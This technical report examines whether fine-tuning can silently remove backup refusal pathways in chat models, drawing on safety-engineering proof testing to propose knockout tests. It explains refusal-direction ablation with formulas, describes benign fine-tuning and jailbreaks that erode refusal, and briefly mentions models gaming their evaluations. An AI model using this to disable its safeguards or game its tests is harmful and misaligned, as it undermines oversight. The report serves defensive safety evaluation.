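# Hidden loss of redundancy in model safety behavior and tests that expose it

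## What losing a backup safety pathway would mean

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for dangerous help. They usually check this by sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it answers. This count doesn't show how many separate mechanisms inside the model support each refusal.

Two chat models can refuse exactly the same harmful requests, and so score the same on an ordinary test, even if one has two independent chains of computation that can each produce a refusal and the other has only one. If one chain is broken in each model, the two-chain model still refuses, while the one-chain model starts to answer. If a customer instead retrains the intact two-chain model for some innocent purpose and happens to destroy one of its chains, the model still refuses the same requests and its score doesn't change, but it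 is now as fragile as the one-chain model.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, built a real pair similar to the imaginary one. They put two versions of Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, through ten rounds of safety training. In each round they located an internal feature that drives refusal, disabled it, and trained the model to refuse without it. In the first version they kept every feature found so far disabled. In the second they disabled only the latest, so the model could still rely on older ones. Both versions initially answered 0% of 200 harmful requests. With all ten features removed, the first version answered 1% and the second 97%. The match with the imaginary pair is loose, since the second version did have several features that could each induce refusal when the researchers switched them on, but those features were not independent.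 The two versions also differed because Coalson and Hong trained them differently, not because either lost a backup through later fine-tuning.

A safety behavior is something a model does to avoid harm, and a *pathway* is a chain of computation inside the model that can produce one. A behavior has *functional redundancy* if it continues whichever one of its pathways fails, and a pathway is *load-bearing* if the behavior fails without it. A *hidden loss* is a fall in functional redundancy that leaves scores on ordinary tests nearly unchanged. Engineers who design alarms and shutdown systems have long worried about the equivalent in hardware, which they call a dangerous undetected failure.

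### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is a network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first *pre-train* the network on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting the weights whenever it makes mistakes. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not been trained as an assistant. Developers do that in *post-training*. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones, often according to human judgments. To teach refusal, they include harmful requests and treat declining as the right answer.

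Most refusals come from this later stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tracked the open model OLMo 3 7B through its training, using another model to judge its answers. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0%. The rate rose again in the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and was 3.9% in the finished model, after reinforcement learning. So even the developer's own training can make a model less safe at some stages.

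Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained each of three models with three methods and found that the method changed how the model computed a refusal internally. No method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping the behavior easy to correct. It is therefore worth measuring how much redundancy each model starts with.

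### What customers do to it afterwards

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialized set of examples. OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization* lists its benefits, including consistently formatted answers, shorter and cheaper prompts, training on private data, and the chance to make a small model do one job as well as a large one. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and mentions improvements with 50 to 100.

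OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will accept no new jobs from existing ones after January 6, 2027. But anyone can still retrain a model whose weights are free to download, and companies do. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes three examples: Thomson Reuters built a legal model on Alibaba's Qwen, Cursor built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, and Cisco built a cybersecurity model on Llama 3.1 8B. Thomson Reuters had first tried light fine-tuning, which made its models better at the target tasks but worse at other things.

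None of these companies set out to weaken a safeguard, but fine-tuning can do so even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Researchers call training on such data *benign fine-tuning*. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, add that the data contain no examples of refusal either. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct how to rob a bank, and it refused. After they trained it briefly on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, it began a numbered plan in response to the same question. When they used the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead, the model still refused.

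### Layers, heads, neurons and the residual stream

To ask whether a pathway survived fine-tuning, one needs a rough picture of where a pathway could be. Chat models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the token's *residual stream*. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the lists, computes something and adds its results back in. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer on the token at position i as two additions:

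x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention part, Attn, has several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) has many *neurons*, which work on one token's list at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, and repeats the process.

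A refusal might come about as follows. Some attention heads carry information about "rob" and "bank" to the end of the prompt, where a chat model's input always has a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. Neurons there respond to the combination and add numbers to the residual stream that make "I can't" a more likely opening than "1." That chain would be one pathway. Since every head and neuron reads from and writes to the same stream, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) emphasizes, a different set of heads and neurons could form a second pathway that pushes toward the same opening.

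A backup pathway can stay inactive while the main one works. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes features critical to refusal that switch on only after experimenters remove another feature. Watching the undisturbed model would not reveal them. Researchers find dependencies between parts of a model by disabling one part and observing the result, a procedure called *knockout* or *ablation*.

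### Removing a direction

Researchers often disable a direction rather than a head or a neuron. The numbers in a token's residual stream at a given layer can serve as the coordinates of a point in activation space, which has thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is an arrow in that space. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to such arrows. Moving the point along the arrow strengthens the concept, and moving it the opposite way weakens it.

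Arditi and colleagues obtained candidates for a *refusal direction* by running a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other. Call the resulting arrow r, and r̂ the same arrow scaled to length 1. To remove the direction from an activation x, they compute

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The number r̂ᵀx measures how far x extends along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by this number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, which the subtraction removes. In two dimensions, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 5), the product is 7, the part along r̂ is (4.2, 5.6), and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r̂. The researchers repeat the operation at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back in. This removal tests whether refusal needs the direction. They also run the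 experiment in reverse, adding r to the activations for a harmless request to test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal.

Coalson and Hong use the same idea for several directions. They build a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, then compute x′ = x − QQᵀx.

Many heads and neurons may write along a single direction, in which case removing it cuts several pathways at once. A pathway may also use several directions and still work after losing any one of them. Treating directions as pathways can therefore mislead. Knocking out a direction gives good evidence about that direction, but drawing conclusions about pathways requires knowing more about which components write to it and read from it.

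### What the score measures

The usual outcome measure is *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers:

harmful compliance = harmful requests answered ÷ harmful requests sent

Many papers call it attack success rate, even when the requests are plain and involve no attack. A *clean test* gives plain harmful requests to an undisturbed model.

Experiments need a way to decide whether a response counts as an answer. The simplest method searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry," which catches standard refusals but ignores the content of other responses. Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score, based on a separate model that classified each response as safe or unsafe. Cao and colleagues had two language models sort responses into refusals, deflections (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text, and counted only compliance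 as an answer. Separating incoherence from compliance matters in knockout experiments, since a knockout can stop a model from refusing simply by making its output incoherent.

Developers often also average the results of several safety tests into a single score. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model family, gives a safety average that combines refusal rates from several collections of harmful requests with tests of social bias, hazardous knowledge and excessive caution. Such an average can hold steady while its components move in opposite directions. But even an exact count of harmful answers on a clean test would not show how many safety pathways the model has.

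### Three cases behind one score

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model and wants to know whether its safety behavior has gotten worse. The company needs to distinguish three situations, and the table shows how much harmful compliance to expect in each.

| Case | Clean test, before fine-tuning | Clean test, after | One pathway disabled, before | One pathway disabled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible loss of safety | low | high | low or high | high |
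| Hidden loss of a backup | low | low | low | high |
| Never had a backup | low | low | high | high |

In experiments by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 34% to 59% after light fine-tuning on general instructions or programming tasks. Any competent clean test would catch a visible loss like this.

Six other light fine-tunes of the same model, on mathematics problems and medical questions, scored between 0.3% and 1.4%. These models look unharmed and may be, but a model would produce such scores whether its backup pathway had survived, had been lost, or had never existed. A model would also still do well on the clean test if fine-tuning destroyed its main pathway and a backup took over, but it would then have no backup left.

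To show a hidden loss, researchers need to run the same knockout on the same model before and after fine-tuning, and the model's safety score without the knockout must not have changed. If they test only the fine-tuned model and refusal collapses, the model has no working backup now, but it may not have had one before. This is a real possibility, since Arditi and colleagues found that removing one direction disables refusal in many released chat models.

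Losing a backup pathway would matter because users can also disable pathways, even without access to the model's internals. Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of jailbreak, prompts worded or scrambled to get around a refusal, and found that all six reduced the activity of the model's main refusal direction, by up to 83%. An independent backup might still have stopped the requests.

The rest of this report is about whether fine-tuning, particularly benign fine-tuning, can cause a hidden loss of redundancy, and which tests would reveal it.

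Most of the available evidence concerns refusal, which is only one safety behavior but is convenient to study because software can easily score thousands of responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also discusses models that fabricate information, give misleading advice, or find loopholes in the tests meant to evaluate them. A model can do any of these without receiving a harmful request. Refusal itself is not uniform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a safety-related refusal direction from three models. The models almost entirely stopped refusing harmful requests from two standard collections, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that called for refusal for reasons other than safety.

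## How engineers treat hidden failures in redundant safety systems

Most safety systems are idle nearly all the time. A chemical plant may run for ten years before it needs a particular shutdown valve. If the valve seizes in the second year, production continues as before, and the operators find out from a test or an accident. Engineers often install a second valve as a backup. This makes the plant safer but also makes a seized valve harder to notice, because the working valve can shut the plant down even in a real emergency.

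IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes methods for quantifying hidden failures. The arithmetic is simple and shows which kinds of test find a failed backup. The next section considers whether it also applies to trained networks.

### Detected and undetected failures

*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, which the British Health and Safety Executive wrote for its inspectors, separates safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure makes the system act when nothing is wrong, typically by shutting down the plant, so people tend to notice it. A dangerous failure can keep the system from acting when it must. Many devices check themselves continuously, and engineers call a dangerous failure *detected* if these self-checks reveal it and *undetected* if they don't. An undetected failure stays in the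 system until somebody tests the equipment or an emergency arises, so the probability that one is present rises with time after each good test.

A *proof test* is a periodic search for hidden failures. IEC 61508 defines its purpose as allowing a repair to restore the system to as-new condition, or as close to that as practical (quoted in Green, 2016, *Proof testing*).

Engineers usually measure a safety system's reliability by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret PFD as both the average probability that the system can't respond to an emergency and the average fraction of a test interval that it spends out of action.

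### One channel

A *channel* is a set of equipment that can perform the safety function by itself, for instance a sensor, a controller and a valve. Suppose that a channel suffers dangerous undetected failures at a constant rate λ per hour, and that engineers give it a proof test every τ hours. The probability that it has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. If the test finds a failure, the engineers repair it, and if it doesn't, the channel is known to work. Either way the probability drops back to zero at each test and then climbs again, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), a guide from an industry group that advises on the standard, finds the average height of one tooth by integrating over it:

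PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

Suppose a channel has a failure rate λ of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 57 years, and the test interval τ is 8,760 hours, or one year. Then λτ is 0.01752, and the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is half that, about 8.8×10⁻³. On average, the channel spends 77 hours a year failed without anyone knowing.

Nearly all of that probability comes from the time that failures go undetected. If the device's own diagnostics caught the same failures and technicians repaired each within a day, the channel would be out of action only during repairs. The PFD would be λ times 24 hours, or 4.8×10⁻⁵, which is about 180 times lower, even though the equipment would fail just as often.

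### Two channels and the failures they share

Now give the channel a twin, and let either one be enough to shut the plant down. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two system and write it 1oo2. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both are dead at time t is (λt)², and its average over a test interval is

(1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3

Squaring the one-channel figure gives (λτ)²/4, which is too low for two channels. Both channels are most likely to be dead just before the test, and this overlap raises the average.

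With the example numbers the formula gives 1.0×10⁻⁴, an 86-fold improvement on one channel. Real systems don't do this well, because some causes disable both channels together. The same technician may miscalibrate both sensors, or the same dirt may block both pipes. These are *common-cause failures*, and the usual way to allow for them is the *beta factor*, β, the fraction of failures that affect all channels at once. The 61508 Association's *Reliability*, in a companion volume on fault-tolerant systems, treats that fraction as though the system had only one channel and the remaining 1 − β as independent:

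PFD = ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

Since β is small, engineers often drop the 1 − β and write the first term as (λτ)²/3. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives an equivalent of this shorter form. For β = 5%, the full formula gives 9.2×10⁻⁵ from independent failures and 4.4×10⁻⁴ from common causes, for a total of 5.3×10⁻⁴, compared with 5.4×10⁻⁴ from the shorter form. Common-cause failures are one in twenty of all failures but account for more than four fifths of the risk.

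If one channel fails and nobody notices, the system's PFD rises to that of a single channel, 8.8×10⁻³, which is about 16 times what its owners believe it is. IEC 61508 sorts systems into safety integrity levels, each covering a factor of ten in PFD. Judged by PFD alone, the system drops from level 3 to level 2.

The factor of 16 depends heavily on β. At 2% it would be 32, and at 10% it would be 9. The more causes of failure two channels share, the less protection the second one adds, and the less is lost when it fails. Shared causes are also why adding channels soon stops helping. A third identical channel in the example would make the independent term negligible but leave the common-cause term at 4.4×10⁻⁴. Engineers therefore put considerable effort into estimating β from field data, as *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) did for the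 petroleum industry.

Engineers can also reduce the risk by staggering the tests. If they still test each channel once a year but test the second six months after the first, the two channels are never most likely to have an undetected failure at the same time, and the independent term falls from (λτ)²/3 to 5(λτ)²/24. The 61508 Association adds that if engineers test the other channel immediately after finding a failed one, they also find common-cause failures sooner, which halves the common-cause term for a pair. Together these changes lower the failure probability in the example from 5.3×10⁻⁴ to 2.8×10⁻⁴ with the same number of scheduled tests.

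These figures are not very reliable beyond the first digit. The model covers random hardware failures at a constant rate, and the 61508 Association warns that site conditions can easily make the true rate three times the textbook rate or a third of it. The ratios are more reliable than the absolute values because an error in λ affects both terms of each ratio.

### Why an end-to-end test misses a dead channel

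Everything so far assumes that engineers test each channel separately. The more natural test is an end-to-end test, in which they create or simulate the dangerous condition and see whether the plant shuts down. Green calls this a functional test and considers what it can find in a system with two sensors. If one sensor has a dangerous fault, the system still responds through the other, and the test passes. The test fails only when both sensors have failed, and even then it doesn't reveal how many faults there are. A proof test should find a fault in either sensor, because it exercises every element.

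An engineer can proof-test the whole chain from sensor to valve, provided the other channel is isolated at the time. However much of the chain a test covers, it must reveal a failed channel even when the other channel works.

How much does it cost to rely on end-to-end tests? Leave common causes aside for the moment and write a for λτ. With yearly tests of each channel, the PFD is a²/3 in every year of the system's life. With yearly end-to-end tests only, and repairs only when a test fails, it grows. By time t after installation each channel has failed with probability of about λt, so both have failed with probability (λt)². But the system passed its test at the start of year k, at time (k − 1)τ, so the channels can't both have been dead by then. Subtracting that possibility leaves

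λ²[t² − (k − 1)²τ²]

as the probability that the system is dead at time t during year k. (Strictly, one should also divide by the probability that it passed, which is close to 1.) The average over the year is

(1/τ) ∫ λ²[t² − (k − 1)²τ²] dt, from t = (k − 1)τ to t = kτ

= a²[(k³ − (k − 1)³)/3 − (k − 1)²]

= a²(k − 2/3)

Adding two cases gives the same result more quickly. The chance that one of the two channels failed in an earlier year is about 2(k − 1)a. A system in that state has the PFD of a single channel, a/2, so this case contributes (k − 1)a². The case where both channels are working at the start of the year and both fail during it adds a²/3. The sum is a²(k − 2/3). Only the first term grows with k, because each passing test leaves earlier failures in place.

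| Year | PFD, each channel tested yearly | PFD, end-to-end tests only | Ratio | Chance that one channel is already dead at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 4.1×10⁻⁴ | 4 | 3% |
| 5 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 1.3×10⁻³ | 13 | 13% |
| 10 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 2.9×10⁻³ | 28 | 25% |

By year ten, λt is no longer very small, so the approximation overstates the ratio, giving 28 where exact exponentials give about 23. The PFD eventually levels off near the one-channel value, because in a very old system that has always passed its tests, one channel has almost certainly failed.

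The test records would not show this. Out of 100 such systems, about 97 would pass all ten yearly tests, and 27 of those would be running on a single channel.

Common-cause failures narrow the gap between the two test methods, because an end-to-end test detects a failure that disables both channels. With β back at 5%, the PFD in year ten is about 2.5×10⁻³ under end-to-end testing, roughly five times the 5.3×10⁻⁴ under per-channel testing.

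### How much a proof test covers

Even testing each channel separately can miss some of the ways a channel fails. *Proof test coverage* is the percentage of dangerous undetected failures that a test exposes. Green compares two tests of a pressure transmitter, a device that converts pressure into an electrical current. In the first, a technician uses a handheld communicator to command various output currents and checks them with a meter, which doesn't test whether the transmitter senses pressure correctly. In the second, the technician applies actual pressure above and below the level at which the system should trip. Green puts the coverage of the first test at 50% and the second at 99%.

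Failures outside a test's coverage build up for as long as the equipment stays in service. If a test has coverage C and engineers replace or fully overhaul the equipment after M hours, the average for one channel is

PFD = Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λM/2

For a device with a failure rate (λ) of 10⁻⁷ per hour and yearly tests, Green gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 4.4×10⁻⁴ if the tests detect every failure, however long the device runs. If they detect 90% of failures, the average PFD over ten years is 8.3×10⁻⁴, nearly double. At 50%, it is 2.4×10⁻³. In the 90% case, the failures that the tests miss contribute about as much to the ten-year average as the failures they detect.

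Testing more often can't make up for a test that misses some faults. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* considers a shutdown valve with invented failure rates that total 0.016 a year. The plant stops only every four years, and with a full test at each stop, the valve's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.032. Moving the valve partway every three months would reveal a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid, but it wouldn't show whether the valve closes tightly or catch some other, unknown faults. Adding this partial test lowers the PFD to 0.015. Repeating it every hour would only lower the PFD to 0.014, because almost all the remaining risk comes from faults the partial test misses.

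HSE adds a rule of thumb that the rate of real emergencies multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that tests find dangerous failures before an emergency occurs. Where some tests are only partial, the relevant interval is the longest one, which is four years in this case.

In its guidance for inspectors, HSE lists reasons why real tests fall short. Testing destroys some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Testing others would expose workers to toxic material or high pressure. Some test methods also can't reveal failures in redundant channels. The extreme case is an end-to-end test of a one-out-of-two system, which has zero coverage of the first channel to fail.

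### Buncefield

On the evening of December 10, 2005, a pipeline began delivering unleaded petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London. The tank had two protections against overfilling, either of which should have been enough. A gauge measured the level, displayed it in the control room and triggered three alarms as the tank filled. An independent switch, set above the highest of these alarms, was supposed to sound a final alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

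According to the COMAH Competent Authority's official account, *Buncefield* (published jointly by the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency in 2011), the gauge stuck at 3:05 on Sunday morning. The display showed a constant level while the tank went on filling, so none of the three alarms went off. The independent switch didn't respond either. At 5:37 petrol started to spill from vents in the roof, and a cloud of vapor spread until it was about 360 meters across. Just after 6:00 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 250,000 liters had escaped by then. The explosion and fire injured over 40 people but killed no one. More than 20 tanks burned, and the fire lasted five days.

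The switch was intact and less than 18 months old, and technicians had tested it periodically. Inside the tank, a floating lid was meant to rise with the petrol and lift a weight, which would move a magnet and trip the switch. To test the switch without filling the tank, a technician raised a lever on the outside, which had the same effect as the rising lid. Afterwards the technician had to return the lever to horizontal, but it could also drop to a lower position. The manufacturer had included that position for switches that guarded against low levels, but it completely disabled switches that guarded against high levels.

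A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer never made this clear, and the firm that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After each test, the technicians left the lever either in the disabling position or free to fall into it. The formulas above assume that a proof test resets the probability of failure to zero, but at Buncefield the test could raise it to one by leaving the switch disabled. Green's advice on test procedures includes returning the system to an operable state at the end.

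The gauge's failures were much more visible. It had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes they called in the contractor. No one found the cause, and the operations manager didn't know how often it was happening. One supervisor had asked for a back-up switch because the gauging system was becoming unreliable. The COMAH Competent Authority describes how the site depended more on the switch as the gauge got worse, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable, but management never looked at the two problems together.

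Nobody would have seen from ordinary operation that the switch was dead, because it was needed only when the gauge stuck and no supervisor noticed. The formulas assume that protections fail at random at a constant rate, which doesn't describe Buncefield well. People disabled the switch through a design flaw and a misunderstanding, and they tolerated the gauge's faults for months. No choice of the failure rate λ would have predicted that, and more frequent tests of the same kind would only have given the technicians more chances to leave the switch's lever in the wrong place.

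### Aviation rules on latent failures

Aviation regulators call a failure *latent* if nothing detects or signals it when it occurs. Until 2024, American rules allowed a manufacturer to certify an airliner in which a latent failure and one further failure could together cause a crash. The Federal Aviation Administration changed this in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule that took effect on September 26 of that year. The agency said that accidents and incidents had occurred partly because design standards did too little to control latent failures. European regulators had adopted similar requirements in January 2020.

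The revised 14 CFR 25.1309 still requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill multiple people and usually destroy the airplane. A catastrophic failure must also be "extremely improbable," which the rule defines as not expected to happen in the whole operational life of all airplanes of that type.

An airplane manufacturer must eliminate, as far as practical, any latent failure that could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous outcome. If eliminating it isn't practical, the manufacturer must minimize the time it can stay hidden. Neither requirement applies if the manufacturer assumes in its calculations that the latent failure has already happened and shows that the system still meets the safety targets, since the airplane then doesn't need the failed backup to meet them.

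The strictest conditions apply to pairs, where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show three things:

1. Adding further fault tolerance is impractical.
2. With either latent failure already present, the average probability that later failures complete the catastrophe is "remote." A remote event isn't expected on any particular airplane in its lifetime but may occur several times across many airplanes of that type.
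3. The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one active failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The second condition concerns what remains after a backup has failed, and the third concerns how likely the backup is to have failed. The third would be demanding for the channel in the worked example. At a failure rate of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, the probability of failure, measured at the end of the inspection interval, reaches the limit of 1 in 1,000 after 500 hours. With yearly tests, it would reach about 17 times that limit.

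The FAA first proposed applying the 1-in-1,000 limit to every significant latent failure that a manufacturer couldn't practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes avionics, objected that this would cover even a latent failure that could do harm only in combination with three or four others. The FAA agreed and turned the broader limit into advice on one way to comply. It also used the term "fault tolerance" where the European rule has "redundancy," because it wanted to set a level of performance and thought manufacturers might read "redundancy" as an instruction to install duplicates.

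Airlines already checked for significant latent failures as industry practice, but the old rules didn't require it. Manufacturers must now identify the scheduled inspections their safety case depends on and list them among the airplane's mandatory airworthiness limitations.

### The nuclear single-failure criterion

Nuclear regulation relies on the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still do its job after any one failure within it. Designers meet this requirement with redundancy, which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation defines as providing alternative equipment so that any one item can perform the function whatever the state of the others. By this definition, a two-channel system with one failed channel has no redundancy left, even though it still works.

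An analyst who applies the criterion carelessly would miss that case by starting with two healthy channels, removing one, and finding that the system survives. If one channel has already been dead for a year, losing the other leaves none. IEEE 603, the American standard for nuclear safety systems, addresses this by requiring the system to survive any single detectable failure on top of all the failures that analysts can identify but no test would detect. The current edition of IEEE's separate standard on applying the criterion to electrical and control equipment, IEEE (2014), has an annex of examples of nondetectable failures.

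The rule lets designers use a probabilistic assessment to leave out failures that aren't credible, as a correction sheet from IEEE (1995) confirms. But they may not leave out a plausible failure merely because it is hard to detect. The analysis treats such a failure as having already happened, so one channel is already lost when the single failure occurs. A designer who wants credit for both channels therefore has to devise a test that detects when either one has failed.

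## Applying the engineering model to a trained network

The argument about hidden failures applies to any system with two parts that can each do the same job and a test that passes when either part works. A chat model with two pathways to refusal, checked with a clean test, fits that description, even though it has no valves or sensors. The other terms translate as follows.

| Safety engineering | Language model |
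|---|---|
| Channel | Pathway |
| Demand (an emergency) | Harmful request |
| Dangerous failure of a channel | Damage that stops a pathway from producing refusals |
| End-to-end test | Clean test |
| Proof test of one channel | Harmful requests sent while the other pathways are knocked out |
| Hours in service | Updates to the model |
| Common-cause failure | One round of fine-tuning that damages several pathways |

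The engineering model's treatment of time needs the most adjustment. A valve corrodes while it waits, but a trained network's weights stay the same until someone changes them. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) makes the same point about software in general. The probability that a pathway has failed therefore jumps each time someone fine-tunes the network, rather than climbing steadily between tests as it does for a valve.

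Zhao also gives the software version of the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

PFD = Σ P(x) F(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 if it doesn't. For refusal, the PFD is the rate of harmful compliance, with each request weighted by how often people send it. A chat model picks its words partly at random, so F(x) would be a probability instead of 0 or 1. The same model can have a low PFD among users who make crude requests and a high one among users who disguise them.

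### A toy model with two pathways

Suppose pathway A alone makes a model refuse 98% of harmful requests, pathway B alone makes it refuse 95%, and their misses are independent. The model answers a harmful request only if both pathways miss it, which happens 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of the time, so it refuses 99.9%. If a customer then fine-tunes the model and happens to destroy B, the refusal rate falls to 98%.

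Harmful compliance has risen twentyfold, but a small test can easily miss the increase. The chance that 100 harmful prompts produce no failures is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%. A single failure wouldn't be conclusive either, because the undamaged model fails at least once in about one in ten such tests.

Disabling A makes the loss obvious. The model then refuses 95% of the requests before fine-tuning, when B still works, and none afterwards, when it has no working pathway left. Two or three prompts are nearly enough to tell these cases apart, since a working B would miss both of two randomly chosen prompts only once in 400 tries.

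| Test | Original model | After losing B | After losing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | 99.9% refused | 98% | 95% |
| A disabled | 95% | 0% | 95% |
| B disabled | 98% | 98% | 0% |

If fine-tuning destroyed B, the model's refusal rate stays at 98% when testers disable B again. Testers don't know in advance which pathway is gone, so they have to disable each one in turn. With three pathways, disabling one at a time wouldn't detect the first loss, because two would remain and disabling either would leave one working. Testers would have to disable two at a time, leaving each pathway to work alone.

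### When both pathways miss the same requests

Independence was a convenient assumption. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the general formula for two programs that back each other up. Applied to two pathways, it is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the pathways tend to miss the same requests. This can happen even if neither pathway influences the other, because some requests are harder to recognize. Suppose 90% of requests are plain, and both pathways catch all of them. The other 10% are disguised, and the pathways independently miss some of these, A 20% and B 50%. Overall, A still misses 2% and B 5%. But both miss 10% × 20% × 50% = 1% of all requests, ten times as many as in the first version of the toy model. Littlewood and colleagues trace this explanation to a 1985 model by Eckhardt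 and Lee.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Clean refusal, original model | Clean refusal, B lost | A disabled, original model | A disabled, B lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 99.9% | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| 50% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 0% |
| 100% | 98% | 98% | 95% | 0% |

In the bottom row, no clean test of any size could detect that B is gone, but the knockout gives the same result in every row. Correlated misses make a hidden loss harder to detect with clean tests without making the knockout less sensitive.

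They also change what the backup is good for. In the bottom row, B never catches a request that A misses, so it adds nothing in normal use. It would still catch 95% of requests if a jailbreak switched off A but not B. The rate at which two pathways miss the same plain requests is not a measure of how often an attack disables both.

Programs developed separately can still fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other, then ran every program on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and the worst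 failed on just under 1% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Four programmers made the same mistake of assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers. The program written by the person with the most experience of real-time systems shared several faults with the others.

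Programs written by AI show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions of the launch program written by coding agents and again found many shared failures. It also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

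Two pathways inside one model have more in common than two of the students who wrote programs for Knight and Leveson. The pathways learn from the same examples in the same training run and may share components, so their misses are unlikely to be independent. But correlated backups can still be worth having. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the combinations were on average ten times as reliable as single programs.

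### The decisive experiment

The decisive test for hidden loss applies the same knockouts to a model and its fine-tuned version when their clean scores match. In the first version of the toy model, disabling A lowers the refusal rate by 4.9 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 98 after.

The original model has to keep refusing under each knockout, which rules out the many released chat models that stop refusing when a single direction is removed.

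Matching the clean scores closely takes many tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must pass about 4,600 tests without failure for us to be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. Most sets of harmful prompts are far smaller, so in practice researchers would match models to within a percentage point or two. That would be close enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the toy model, but not a subtle one.

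Suitable fine-tuned models may already exist. Cao and colleagues produced 138 of them with 200 training steps each, and harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84. The other 54 are good candidates to test for hidden losses, after excluding those whose scores changed noticeably.

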